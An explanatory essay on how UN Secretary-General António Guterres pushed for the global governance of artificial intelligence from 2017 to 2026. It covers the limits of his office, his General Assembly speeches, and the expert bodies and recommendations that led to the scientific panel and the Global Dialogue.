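# António Guterres and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, 2017–2026

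## What a UN Secretary-General can do about a new technology

António Guterres has been Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) since 1 January 2017. He is a former prime minister of Portugal and spent the decade before taking the job running the UN's refugee agency. The Secretary-General heads the staff that works for all 193 UN member states. In June 2021 the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, appointed him to a second term, from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Selecting and Appointing*. The Security Council has to recommend a successor, and on 4 December 2026 it was still undecided between eight candidates, according to AP's *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

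Guterres raised artificial intelligence (AI) in his first speech to the general debate, the addresses that world leaders give every September, and made it a main subject of his last. In between, governments set up a scientific panel on AI and a recurring UN meeting about it, both of which he had championed. He also asked for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and for common safeguards on the most capable AI systems. These are harder to achieve because they would limit what armies and companies may do.

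Colum Lynch, a reporter who has long covered the UN, offers an explanation for Guterres's turn to AI in Envoy's *A Ferrari Driven Like a Fiat 500?*, a 2026 assessment of Guterres's decade in office. Guterres personally joined peace talks on Cyprus and Libya, and both efforts failed. Lynch thinks Guterres decided he had little room to mediate while the big powers were at odds, and so turned towards climate diplomacy, humanitarian deals and long-term questions such as AI. The dates fit this explanation only in part, because Guterres first spoke about AI in the general debate in 2017, before the Libyan failure and before the pandemic, when Lynch thinks he rethought the job.

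### What the Charter allows

A few short articles of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, define the Secretary-General's office. Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the "chief administrative officer". Article 98 requires him to report annually to the General Assembly and to carry out other tasks given to him by the Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and the Trusteeship Council. Article 99 allows him to bring any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace to the attention of the Security Council, the 15-member body for peace and security in which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France hold a veto. Most of what a Secretary-General does about a subject like AI is not spelled out in these articles but has developed from them through practice.

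Kofi Annan (2006), in his *Foreword* to a book of essays on the office, drew on his ten years in the post to describe that practice. A Secretary-General mediates quietly between governments, speaks publicly for the Charter's values from what the book calls the "bully pulpit", and makes proposals for member states to debate. Annan wrote that governments do not always welcome these proposals and almost never accept them unchanged, yet keep asking for a text to start from. He also saw that mediation and public criticism conflict, because a Secretary-General can often protect the weak only by keeping the confidence of the strong. On AI the strong are few, and Guterres said in November 2026 that only two countries and a limited number of companies can turn it into weapons, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

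A report raises a subject more formally than a speech. Under Article 15 the Assembly must receive and consider reports from the UN's other organs, so a report at least puts its subject in front of governments. *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's 2021 report on reforming the UN, called for a Summit of the Future, and governments held one in 2024.

A Secretary-General can also appoint advisers. Annan explained that eminent people from different regions often agree more easily in a small group, speaking for themselves, than they would as officials of their governments. Once they agree, their names make an idea look less utopian, and the Secretary-General can put it to member states with more authority than if it were only his own. Annan added that the method had failed several times. Guterres used it twice for digital technology, in 2018 and 2023.

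A Secretary-General's power to convene rests mostly on custom. In November 2026 Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected some 150 participants, including ministers, AI industry leaders and the heads of AI safety institutes, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). They planned for calls to action and pledges, with no negotiated outcome. A host can assemble people quickly on those terms, but the participants take on no obligations. For a special session of the General Assembly, Article 20 of the UN Charter requires a request from the Security Council or a majority of members before the Secretary-General may summon one.

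The Secretary-General also appoints the Secretariat's staff, under rules that the General Assembly sets. Guterres's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies is the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill. The Secretary-General chairs a board that brings together the heads of the UN's agencies twice a year, according to the UN's description of the role. Two of those agencies have done much of the UN's work on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), in Geneva, coordinates the use of radio frequencies, sets technical standards for telecommunications, and runs a yearly summit called AI for Good. The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) is based in Paris, and its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

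Secretaries-General seldom use Article 99, which sounds like the strongest of their powers. Annan never invoked it, and Guterres did so in December 2023 to call for a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza. He had spoken to the Security Council about AI that July without invoking it, since a Secretary-General does not need Article 99 to speak at a meeting the Council is already holding. In either case, he can obtain only a hearing. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto any measure the Council considers.

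### What the office lacks

Guterres told the Associated Press in January 2022, "I can persuade. I can mediate, but I have no power," in an interview republished in AzVision's *World in deeper crisis due to COVID-19, climate change* (2022). By 2024 he was saying he had "no power and no money". Anwarul Chowdhury, a former senior UN official, repeated that remark in IPS's *What is the World’s Most “Demanding and Impossible Job”?* (2024). Chowdhury argued that every Secretary-General knows the limits of the job, and that Guterres should have pointed them out on taking office, not after nearly eight years.

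A Secretary-General has no vote in the General Assembly or the Security Council and cannot make law or set his own budget. Under Articles 17 and 18 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly approves the budget by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and divides the cost among the member states. A new body for AI therefore needs either a share of that budget or voluntary contributions, which donors can decline to renew.

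The Secretary-General has even less power over companies, which are not members of the UN. Neither the Secretary-General nor the Assembly can order an AI developer to test a system, disclose an incident or stop a release. A government can, if it has jurisdiction over the company or controls a market where the company wants to sell. Mottley made much the same point in Bridgetown. According to allAfrica, she warned that power will keep concentrating in a few hands unless governments are prepared to pass laws and set rules.

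Dependence on powerful member states also limits the Secretary-General. *The Role of the UN Secretary-General*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives several cases. The United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the Secretary-General before Annan. In 2017 it blocked Guterres's choice of an envoy to Libya, although the Charter leaves that appointment to the Secretary-General. Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, removed a Saudi-led coalition from a UN list of groups that had exploited children, under threat of heavy cuts to humanitarian funding. UN agencies can resist too. Devex's *How much power does the UN secretary-general have to reform the body?* reports that when Guterres proposed closing UNAIDS, the HIV agency, by the end of 2026, its officials replied that the decision belonged to member states and governing bodies.

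Two people whom Envoy interviewed lean different ways on how much of a disappointing result is due to the office of Secretary-General and how much to Guterres himself. Rhonda King, a former ambassador of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, credits him with reforming what he could from his own office and holds member states responsible for the rest. Abiodun Williams, who worked for both Annan and Ban, thinks that a Secretary-General who offers workable solutions may find governments asking for more. They were talking about wars and management, but both views apply to AI. Whether Guterres used the means he had is a fair question, but it is separate from whether governments then did their part.

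### Five kinds of document

Calls, reports, resolutions and compacts are common in UN news and easy to confuse. They differ in who has to agree to them and in what they bind.

| Document | Who must agree | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The Secretary-General | Nobody |
| Advisory report | The experts who write it | Nobody, including the Secretary-General who asked for it |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the states voting; two-thirds on important questions | The UN itself, on matters such as its budget and new bodies; for states' conduct it is generally a recommendation |
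| Compact | The governments that negotiate and adopt it | Nobody in law; governments make a political commitment |
| Treaty | Each state for itself, by a formal act such as ratification | The states that have consented, once the treaty is in force |

A General Assembly resolution can generally only recommend, but some Assembly decisions, such as approving the budget, bind members, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1988), the record of the UK Parliament. Article 22 of the UN Charter also lets the Assembly create the subsidiary bodies it needs. The Assembly therefore cannot require any country to test its AI models, but it can create a panel of scientists, set its task and decide how to fund it. A state that voted against the panel cannot undo it alone.

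The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024, is not legally binding. The word "compact" does not determine this, because a treaty is a written agreement that states conclude under international law, whatever they call it. Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* gives "convention", "covenant", "agreement" and "protocol" as possible names. Officials can still cite the Compact as a mandate when they propose the next step, and critics can hold a government to words that it accepted.

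A treaty creates legal duties only for states that consent to it. According to South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, a state can consent by definitive signature, ratification, acceptance, approval or accession. A country that wants to keep its autonomous weapons can decline to join. A treaty's rules apply to companies indirectly, when a state that has joined writes those rules into its own law.

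Guterres has asked for different kinds of documents for different AI risks. He wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons. For the risks of advanced AI, he proposed a "risk management framework" in 2026, and at Bridgetown he urged states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill, his envoy, told reporters that countries could use the framework to build up their own arrangements for AI safety, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Governments can agree to such a framework sooner than to a treaty, but they can also ignore it with fewer consequences.

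### From a warning to a working body

No rule lays down how an idea becomes a UN institution, but the usual route has seven steps.

1. The Secretary-General gives a public warning that a problem exists and that nobody is dealing with it at world level.
2. A group of experts, whom he appoints, reports on what to do.
3. Governments negotiate a mandate, a text in which they agree that the UN should act and roughly how.
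4. The Assembly passes a modalities resolution, which settles the practical terms: how many members the new body has, who nominates them, how long they serve, what they may examine and who pays.
5. Someone appoints the members. Depending on the resolution, the Secretary-General may choose them himself or only propose names.
6. Money and staff have to arrive, from the regular budget or from donors.
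7. The body produces its first report or holds its first meeting.

A Secretary-General controls the first two steps, but the idea can fail at the third. From then on, governments may shrink it, delay it or attach conditions. The modalities resolution is a good place to do so, since a body with a narrow remit or no money may do little. The Secretary-General regains some influence when the body needs members.

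Guterres recounted the history of AI at the UN when he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in a speech published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He said that he had warned the Assembly in 2017, that his expert body had called for global governance in 2023, and that agreements among governments had supplied the mandate in 2024. A scientific panel would now provide evidence, and the Dialogue would have to give direction. The timeline in Johnson's UN News article on the same event, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, also goes straight from 2017 to 2023.

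Both versions leave out six slow years. Almost nine years passed between the first warning and the first Dialogue, but most of the visible progress came in the last three, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made AI a subject for every government. The expert body, the mandate, the modalities resolution and the first findings of the scientific panel came ten or eleven months apart. That pace is quick for the UN but slow compared with the spread of the technology, which according to Guterres reached a billion people in two years.

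The main dates are these:

- 19 September 2017: Guterres raises AI in his first address to the general debate.
- 2018–2019: The Digital Cooperation Panel, his first expert body on digital technology, meets and reports.
- September 2021: He publishes *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for reforming the UN.
- 18 July 2023: He addresses the Security Council on AI and international security.
- 20 July 2023: In *A New Agenda for Peace*, he asks for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.
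- October 2023: He convenes the High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 experts.
- 22 September 2024: Governments adopt the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future.
- August 2025: The General Assembly passes the modalities resolution for a scientific panel and a global dialogue.
- June 2026: The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns of possible catastrophic harm.
- 6–7 July 2026: Governments and other participants meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
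- 22 September 2026: Guterres makes AI a main theme of his last address to the general debate.
- 23 November 2026: Barbados and the UN hold the Bridgetown summit on AI safety.

Each section below covers one of the tasks behind these dates, starting with the speeches, and whether it was done.

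## Putting AI on the agenda: the speeches from 2017 to early 2026

Guterres first spoke about AI as Secretary-General in June 2017, when the ITU, a UN agency, held its first AI for Good summit in Geneva. AI was not yet one of his main subjects. In *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (2017), he mentioned his background in engineering and promised to promote cooperation between countries on AI. According to ITU's transcript, he warned about jobs and said that developing countries could gain from AI but ran the highest risk of being left behind. He also offered the UN as a place to discuss these issues.

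### The 2017 address

Three months later, in his *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (2017), Guterres told presidents and prime ministers about seven threats, starting with nuclear weapons. AI came under the sixth, the "dark side" of innovation, in two sentences between the dark web and genetic engineering. He said that AI could speed up development and improve lives, but warned that it could also hit labour markets hard and affect "global security and the very fabric of societies".

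That is the English wording, which Guterres quoted again in July 2026. He spoke this part in French, and said "la société mondiale" (global society) where the English has "global security". This matters a little for dating his concern with AI and war, because the sentences he spoke do not connect the two.

He then switched to Spanish to make his request. He said that governments and international organisations were not ready and that traditional regulation no longer worked. He called for new thinking on strategy, ethics and regulation, and said the UN was willing to be a forum where governments, companies, academics and civil society could discuss the way forward. He did not ask for a treaty, a panel or money. The Global Dialogue of July 2026 is roughly the forum he offered nine years earlier.

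### How the emphasis moved

The table covers what he said about AI in each general debate address, along with the other digital dangers he named beside it.

| Year | Risk named | Benefit named | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Disrupted labour markets; damage to the fabric of society | Faster development, better lives | New thinking on ethics and regulation, with the UN as a forum |
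| 2018 | Lost jobs; disinformation; weapons that choose their own targets | Translation, medical diagnosis, progress on development | Cooperation between governments, companies and researchers, using the UN as a platform |
| 2019 | A world split between two powers, each with its own internet and AI | None in the passage on AI | A single world economy under international law |
| 2020 | The same split, hardening into a military one | None in the passage on AI | Efforts to prevent the split |
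| 2021 | Rival approaches to AI; manipulation through personal data; autonomous weapons | Wider internet access | A ban on autonomous weapons; internet access for everyone by 2030 |
| 2022 | Damage to information, the media and democracy | Curing disease, connecting people | Guardrails for new technologies |
| 2023 | Generative AI that people cannot control; disinformation; surveillance | "Much promise", in general terms | A Global Digital Compact, an expert body, and talks on a possible AI agency |
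| 2024 | Power in the hands of a few companies; a world split in two | A force for good, in general terms | Management of AI at world level, through the UN |
| 2025 | AI outpacing regulation; concentrated power; mass surveillance and social control | The "greater good", in general terms | Universal guardrails, common standards, and help for poorer countries to build AI |

Technology rose quickly on Guterres's agenda, and his *Address to the General Assembly* (2018) focused on only two challenges, climate change and the risks of new technology. He said AI could, for example, help doctors with diagnoses and connect people who speak different languages. His first warning was about jobs. He said workers would need retraining on a scale nobody had imagined, and governments might eventually have to consider a universal basic income. He also warned about terrorists and criminals misusing technology,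 disinformation campaigns that were polarising communities, and the chance of a massive cyberattack in any new war. He called the prospect of machines with the power to take human life "morally repugnant".

The same month he issued a *Strategy on New Technologies*, which covered AI together with biotechnology, blockchain and robotics. It was an internal document that committed the UN's agencies and staff to learning more about the technologies, encouraging public discussion of them, supporting talks on norms and cooperation, and helping governments build up their own expertise. One of its five principles was to "be humble and continue to learn", which fairly described the UN's position on AI in 2018. Another was to build on mandates the UN already had, so the strategy did not depend on a vote by member states, but it also gave the UN no new authority over AI.

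For the next three years Guterres talked about AI mainly as part of the rivalry between the United States and China. In his *Address of UN Secretary-General Antonio Guterres to the UN General Assembly* (2019), he warned of a "Great Fracture", in which the two largest economies would each build a separate internet, currency and AI capacity. He repeated the warning in 2020 and, in slightly different words, in 2021. In these passages he worried less about what an AI system might do than about what the two governments might do to each other over AI.

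Outside the general debate, he addressed a wider range of issues. In January 2020, when he presented his priorities for the year, he named the "dark side of the digital world" as one of four horsemen threatening the future. CADE's *UN Secretary-General addresses the ‘dark side of the digital world’* lists the problems he meant: jobs lost to automation, terrorists' misuse of cyberspace, cybercrime and fake news. He also spoke about the rapid development of AI and autonomous weapons. Within weeks, the pandemic had taken priority over all of these issues.

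Disinformation and democracy became prominent in Guterres's speeches on AI in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. He said that AI could compromise information systems, the media and democracy itself, and complained that the world had nothing in place to deal with the threat.

In 2023 he spoke about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) for the first time in the general debate, warning that it could lead to more danger than people can control. He still gave most of his attention to harms already under way. *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), by Digital Watch, an observatory that follows the debate every year and is run by the diplomatic training organisation Diplo, records his concern about hate speech and conspiracy theories on social media, which AI often amplifies, and about surveillance and data harvesting on a scale not seen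 before. In 2024 he returned to the "Great Fracture", warning, according to Digital Watch's summary, of separate internets and economies unless the world manages AI together.

By 2025 Guterres's main theme was power. In the *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate* that September, he said AI was advancing faster than regulation and was "concentrated in a few hands". He warned about tools for mass surveillance, social control, disruption and even destruction, and said no company should be above the law. He was much vaguer about AI's benefits than in 2018, when he had talked about doctors and translation, and now wanted to steer AI "for the greater good". But his requests had become more specific. In 2017 he had asked for an open-ended conversation, and now he asked for common standards, a scientific panel and finance for computing power, data and skills in developing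 countries.

Guterres's emphasis broadly shifted from jobs to disinformation, then to concentrated power and finally to loss of control, but his early speeches already contained much of what came later. He raised disinformation and autonomous weapons in 2018. In another speech, probably from late that year, he listed "human agency, the problems of control, and artificial intelligence" among his concerns, according to the United Nations text. For a long time, though, he said little about loss of control. When he said in 2025 that technology must be "our servant – not our master", nearly all the dangers he then named were things that people do with AI. Machines that act with little human oversight became a main point only in July 2026, and he built his September 2026 address around safeguards for the most powerful systems.

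In January 2026, Guterres still presented AI chiefly as a problem of who holds power. In the *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly* (2026), his last speech on his priorities for the year, he set out three principles and discussed AI under the first, respect for the UN Charter. He said that the richest one percent hold 43 percent of the world's financial assets, and that a handful of people can sway elections or bend the rules that govern everyone else. His main example was AI, which he considered too consequential for a few companies to control alone or to tune for attention and outrage. He also asked how to protect children from "the tyranny of the algorithm", and wanted humanity to steer technology and not the reverse.

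### Did only two other leaders mention AI in 2017?

In Geneva in July 2026, Guterres said that only two other leaders had "even uttered the words" artificial intelligence in 2017. The Washington Times (2023) quotes him making the same claim in his 2023 address.

Other counts agree with him, though they may not be independent. AP's *AI is on the world's mind*, published just after the 2023 debate, gives three speakers for 2017, which matches his account if he is the third. AP gives no source for the number, and its reporter may have taken it from his speech the week before. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts two speeches, citing Digital Watch. If one of those was Guterres's, only one other speaker mentioned AI, one fewer than he remembers. Digital Watch's *United Nations General Assembly* (2017), written at the time, lists the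 benefits of new technologies, cybercrime and violent extremism as leaders' main digital topics, but not AI.

The claim is probably right, or wrong by a speech or two. Readers can check it in the University of Birmingham's *United Nations General Debate Corpus*, an online archive of speeches since 1946, searchable by word and year. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss leaders who talked only about robots or automation. The speeches are also in several languages, and Guterres himself used the French term, "intelligence artificielle".

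Guterres was no longer alone in raising AI by the 2018 debate, when France, Mexico, Namibia and Britain all brought it up. France wanted to reconcile AI's development with ethical rules. Britain talked about investment and jobs. Mexico pointed out that it and other countries had already been promoting a yearly General Assembly review of how rapid technological change, especially AI, affected the UN's development goals.

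Diplo has the best counts for later years. Its Digital Watch summary, *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022), found that 91 countries and the European Union (EU) spoke about digital issues that year, almost twice as many as five years earlier. Interest in technology was therefore rising well before ChatGPT, though AI was a small part of it. The summary highlights the Philippines, which wanted rules against turning AI into a weapon, and Rwanda, which saw uses for AI in peacebuilding.

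A year later, Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* counted 94 speakers on digital themes (including Guterres, the Holy See and the EU), hardly more than in 2022. But 39 speeches dealt with AI, which Digital Watch calls a sharp rise. AP's count for 2023 is lower, at more than 20 speakers, presumably because AP used a stricter test or an earlier cut-off. On either count, leaders who already spoke about technology seem to have added AI to what they said about it.

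Even so, Guterres exaggerated when he told the 2023 debate that AI was "on everyone's lips". Thirty-nine speeches is about one in five. UN News' *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* reported that a UN analysis of 178 speeches that year found climate, development and peace mattered most to leaders. In 2024 the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan and other emergencies dominated the week, although Just Security (2024), an American law and policy site, also called AI a key topic.

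### Did he set the agenda or follow it?

Guterres told the Geneva meeting in July 2026 that AI's place at the heart of the world's common future "did not happen by accident", and credited years of work by UN agencies. His speeches are good evidence of what he asked for and when, but weak evidence that he caused the rise in attention, and the timing counts against that explanation. He raised AI year after year from 2017, but other leaders rarely mentioned it until the first general debate after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when mentions jumped. Digital Watch and AP both name ChatGPT as the trigger, and AP still dated the boom from its release in *AI joins list of global challenges on agenda for UN meeting* (Arab News, 2025). AP also points to a May 2023 statement in which hundreds of technology leaders and scientists, including the head of OpenAI, warned of a risk of extinction from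 AI. Presidents therefore had reasons to raise AI in September 2023 that did not depend on Guterres.

National governments were also setting their own agenda on AI. Britain used the 2023 debate to advertise its AI Safety Summit, which it held that November. South Korea and France hosted the next ones, with India to follow. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) credits these summits with several international declarations and with progress towards AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The first summit came too late to explain the jump of September 2023, but the meetings kept ministers working on AI afterwards, outside the UN. Natorski argues more generally that states keep the decisive say in setting the AI agenda, even where companies and civil society take part.

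His influence is easier to see in the measures some governments supported once they were paying attention. In 2023, according to Digital Watch's country-by-country list, Singapore, South Korea, Monaco and Slovenia supported his planned expert body on AI. Barbados backed him on a regulatory framework, and Antigua and Barbuda endorsed his 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most of this support came from small states. The United States said it would work with international bodies and others. The transcripts in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* (2023) show a wide range of opinions on the danger itself. Israel and Britain called for serious global action, while Malta was dismissive.

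Two years after that, Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA80* reported that the first day of the 2025 debate had revolved around keeping technology a servant of humanity and not its master. Guterres had used almost the same words that morning, and it is hard to tell whether other leaders shared his view or the summary borrowed his phrase. The response to his priorities speech in January 2026 was less flattering. In the United Nations' summary of the discussion that followed, *Tackle Injustice, Impunity Head On, Secretary-General Urges Delegates*, delegates talk about debt, climate finance, Gaza and the Security Council, and only Portugal, his own country, is recorded as praising the UN's work on guardrails for AI.

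In 2023 Guterres had a venue ready in the UN, which he had been offering as a forum since 2017. Countries that the national summits had left on the margins wanted one. Nigeria's communications minister, Olatunbosun Tijani, complained in New York that week that the West had led even the conversation on governance, AP reported, and the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Omar Al-Olama, called the UN "the only body that is inclusive". Guterres planned to name the members of his advisory body within weeks and to have its first recommendations by the end of the year.

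## Convening experts: the two advisory bodies and what they proposed

A Secretary-General can set up an expert group without a vote by governments. He chooses the members, writes their instructions and finds donors to pay for the work. Governments can easily accept this because they do not have to follow the group's advice or even reply to it. Guterres set up two such groups: the Digital Cooperation Panel in 2018, which covered AI among other subjects, and the Advisory Body in 2023, which dealt only with AI.

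### The Digital Cooperation Panel and the Roadmap

Guterres established the Digital Cooperation Panel on 12 July 2018, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2019), which reports on UN meetings. Its 20 members spoke for themselves, not for their employers. The co-chairs were the American philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The other members included Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and the economist Jean Tirole. The panel met in person in September 2018 and January 2019 and delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019.

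The panel made five sets of recommendations, on access to the digital economy, skills, human rights, security and international cooperation. AI came under human rights, where the panel wanted people to be able to explain AI systems' decisions and be accountable for them, and wrote that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines". On cooperation, it offered three models without choosing between them: a stronger Internet Governance Forum (the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy), a system that spread the work over many separate networks, and one that treated digital technology as a commons.

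The panel also wanted a "global commitment for digital cooperation" by 2020, but governments did not agree on anything that broad until the Global Digital Compact in 2024. At the report's launch, Guterres called the UN itself "unprepared" and existing digital governance "old, fragmented and reactive", according to UN News' *UN makes ‘declaration of digital interdependence’, with release of tech report*.

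His formal answer was the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, which the United Nations (2020) issued that May. UN staff had first contacted member states and more than 300 organisations, and over 100 sent comments. The AI recommendation drew hundreds of responses. Guterres identified three gaps. Developing countries were largely missing from the main AI forums. No common platform connected the more than 160 sets of AI principles. Public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee AI or use it well.

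He promised an advisory body on AI cooperation to deal with all three, but took more than three years to appoint one. In 2020 he had planned to give seats to member states and UN agencies alongside companies, academics and civil society, but the body he convened in 2023 consisted of individuals.

### A technology envoy on leave

The Roadmap also promised a technology envoy, who would advise the UN's leaders and give governments and companies one person to approach. On 22 January 2021 Guterres named Fabrizio Hochschild to the post, a Chilean who had worked for the UN since 1988 and had handled the follow-up to the Digital Cooperation Panel. Within days the UN put him on leave while it investigated complaints of harassment and abuse of authority. Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021) reports that three women had complained, while PassBlue's *UN Signals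 That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021) puts the number at four.

Hochschild denied wrongdoing and challenged the investigators' findings, which the UN did not publish. According to PassBlue, the UN decided that December not to renew his contract, and he appealed. Guterres's spokesman said the Secretary-General had not known of the complaints when he appointed Hochschild. The Hill's *UN tech envoy out after investigation into workplace misconduct* cites a report that Guterres's chief of cabinet had answered emails about the complaints roughly a month before the appointment.

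The appointment had other critics. In October 2020 the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, had asked Guterres to appoint someone with technical expertise and to do so openly. Hochschild called himself "a relative newcomer to the tech field". A Western diplomat told PassBlue that the UN would normally have invited governments to nominate candidates.

European countries and foundations paid for most of the post because the regular budget did not cover it, and the investigation made it harder to raise more money. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, a UN official who also had another job, ran the office until Amandeep Singh Gill took over in June 2022, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022).

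According to an ITU page on the UN's AI activities, this office was supposed to organise the AI advisory body, so its 17 months without a permanent head probably delayed the work. The vacancy does not explain the whole delay, because another 16 months passed after Gill arrived, and Guterres announced the body only after ChatGPT had come out.

### How Guterres chose the Advisory Body

Guterres launched the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he declined to go into "doomsday scenarios" and spoke about disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud. He asked the body for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on risks, opportunities and international governance, and said they would feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact.

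Governments could nominate candidates, and a public call invited others, but Guterres chose the members. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports more than 2,000 nominations, while a set of slides from the advisory body reports over 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both may be right if some people were nominated more than once. The 39 members he chose came from 33 countries. Some news reports give 38, probably because the terms of reference provided for 38 members and a member secretary. Gill, whose office supplied the secretariat, is on the final list and evidently filled the member secretary's seat.

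Several members worked for companies that had a stake in the advice. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, then the Spanish official in charge of AI. Mira Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton headed responsible AI at Microsoft, and Hiroaki Kitano was Sony's chief technology officer. But Guterres also chose Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for criticizing the data that companies use to train AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who has long argued for regulating technology companies. The members included people from the United States, China and Russia.

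An obvious objection to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI is that a Google executive should not help lead a group that advises on how to govern companies like Google. GZERO Media's *The UN takes on AI* (2023) noted at the time that executives were among the members. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), makes the objection more awkward by stating that the concentration of decision-making in the AI sector "cannot be justified". The UN answered that members served in a personal capacity, but this is a weak answer because an executive keeps the same employer and often its shares. Better answers are that the body had a mix of members and that it needed people who know how companies build these systems.

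It is hard to tell whether the executives softened the advice, because the report gives a majority view and does not record who dissented on what. None of its recommendations would force a company to do anything, which would suit the industry, but the members blamed governments' lack of interest in a stronger body.

The Advisory Body published its interim report in December 2023, less than two months after its launch. The report set out five principles for governing AI: include everyone, serve the public interest, govern data along with AI, work through a universal network of governments and others, and build on the UN Charter and human rights law. It also listed the functions needed at the global level before saying which institution should perform them.

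The members then consulted for about eight months. They held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts, on subjects from farming to the rule of law, and received over 250 written submissions. In May 2024 Gill's office surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries, and 71 percent were concerned or very concerned that AI's harms would become substantially worse or more widespread within 18 months. The office built its invitation list from its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, so the sample was not random, and half the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group.

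### The seven recommendations

*Governing AI for Humanity* came out in September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. It looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's and the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit. Seven rich countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The Advisory Body also found that existing efforts were poorly coordinated and few promises led to action, and it made seven recommendations.

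1. A scientific panel of volunteer experts would publish a yearly report on what AI can do, its risks and what remains uncertain. It would also produce quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers emerged. Governments know less about AI than the companies that build it, and the members thought that one shared assessment would be more efficient than many separate ones. They took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, as a precedent.

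2. A policy dialogue would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings. Participants would compare rules, discuss the panel's findings and, if they chose, report AI incidents that had overwhelmed a national agency. The aim was to include the countries that other forums leave out, and to stop governments from competing to have the weakest rules.

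3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for testing AI, and identify what was missing. The number of AI standards from the main international standards bodies had risen from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024. But these bodies had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency".

4. A capacity development network would link training centres, ideally with one or two in every region. They would teach officials how to govern AI and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computing power and data. The members thought that separate projects for skills, data and computing had been too disjointed, and wanted countries to build up all three together.

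5. A global fund for AI would collect money, computing time and other help from public and private donors for countries that could not otherwise get them. Not one of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country, although the members admitted that this was only a rough indicator. They did not promise anyone the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to obtain. The fund was to "put a floor under the AI divide", for instance by helping a country train a small model that advises farmers in their own language.

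6. A global AI data framework would set common definitions and principles for training data, with model contracts for sharing it across borders. It would also encourage data trusts, in which trustees control access to people's data on terms that those people set. The members compared the market in training data to the "wild west" and worried that countries would compete by lowering their requirements. The framework would not create new legal rights.

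7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General. Many UN agencies deal with some part of AI, but none covers all of it. The office would be small, borrow some of its staff from those agencies and concentrate on civilian uses.

Some proposals are much more precise than others. The scientific panel has a clear product and timetable. But the members described the fund's size only as "relatively modest", left the full details of the data framework to others, and gave no budget for the AI office. Reporting incidents would be voluntary, although companies and governments have good reason to keep quiet about the worst ones.

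In the members' defence, they had a year and no authority to commit anyone's money. They said they had aimed at what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, and the AI office's first-year tasks included a classification of AI risks, a review of AI policies around the world and quarterly reports to member states. The fund was to pay for its first projects within six months of being established. Although the plan included seven institutions, Artigas and Manyika expressed a modest hope in an opinion article about the report, that it would start an urgent global conversation.

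Governments accepted the proposals for a scientific panel and a dialogue, as AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) notes. They also asked Guterres for voluntary funding options for capacity-building, and these options were to take the proposed fund into account.

### The argument over an AI agency

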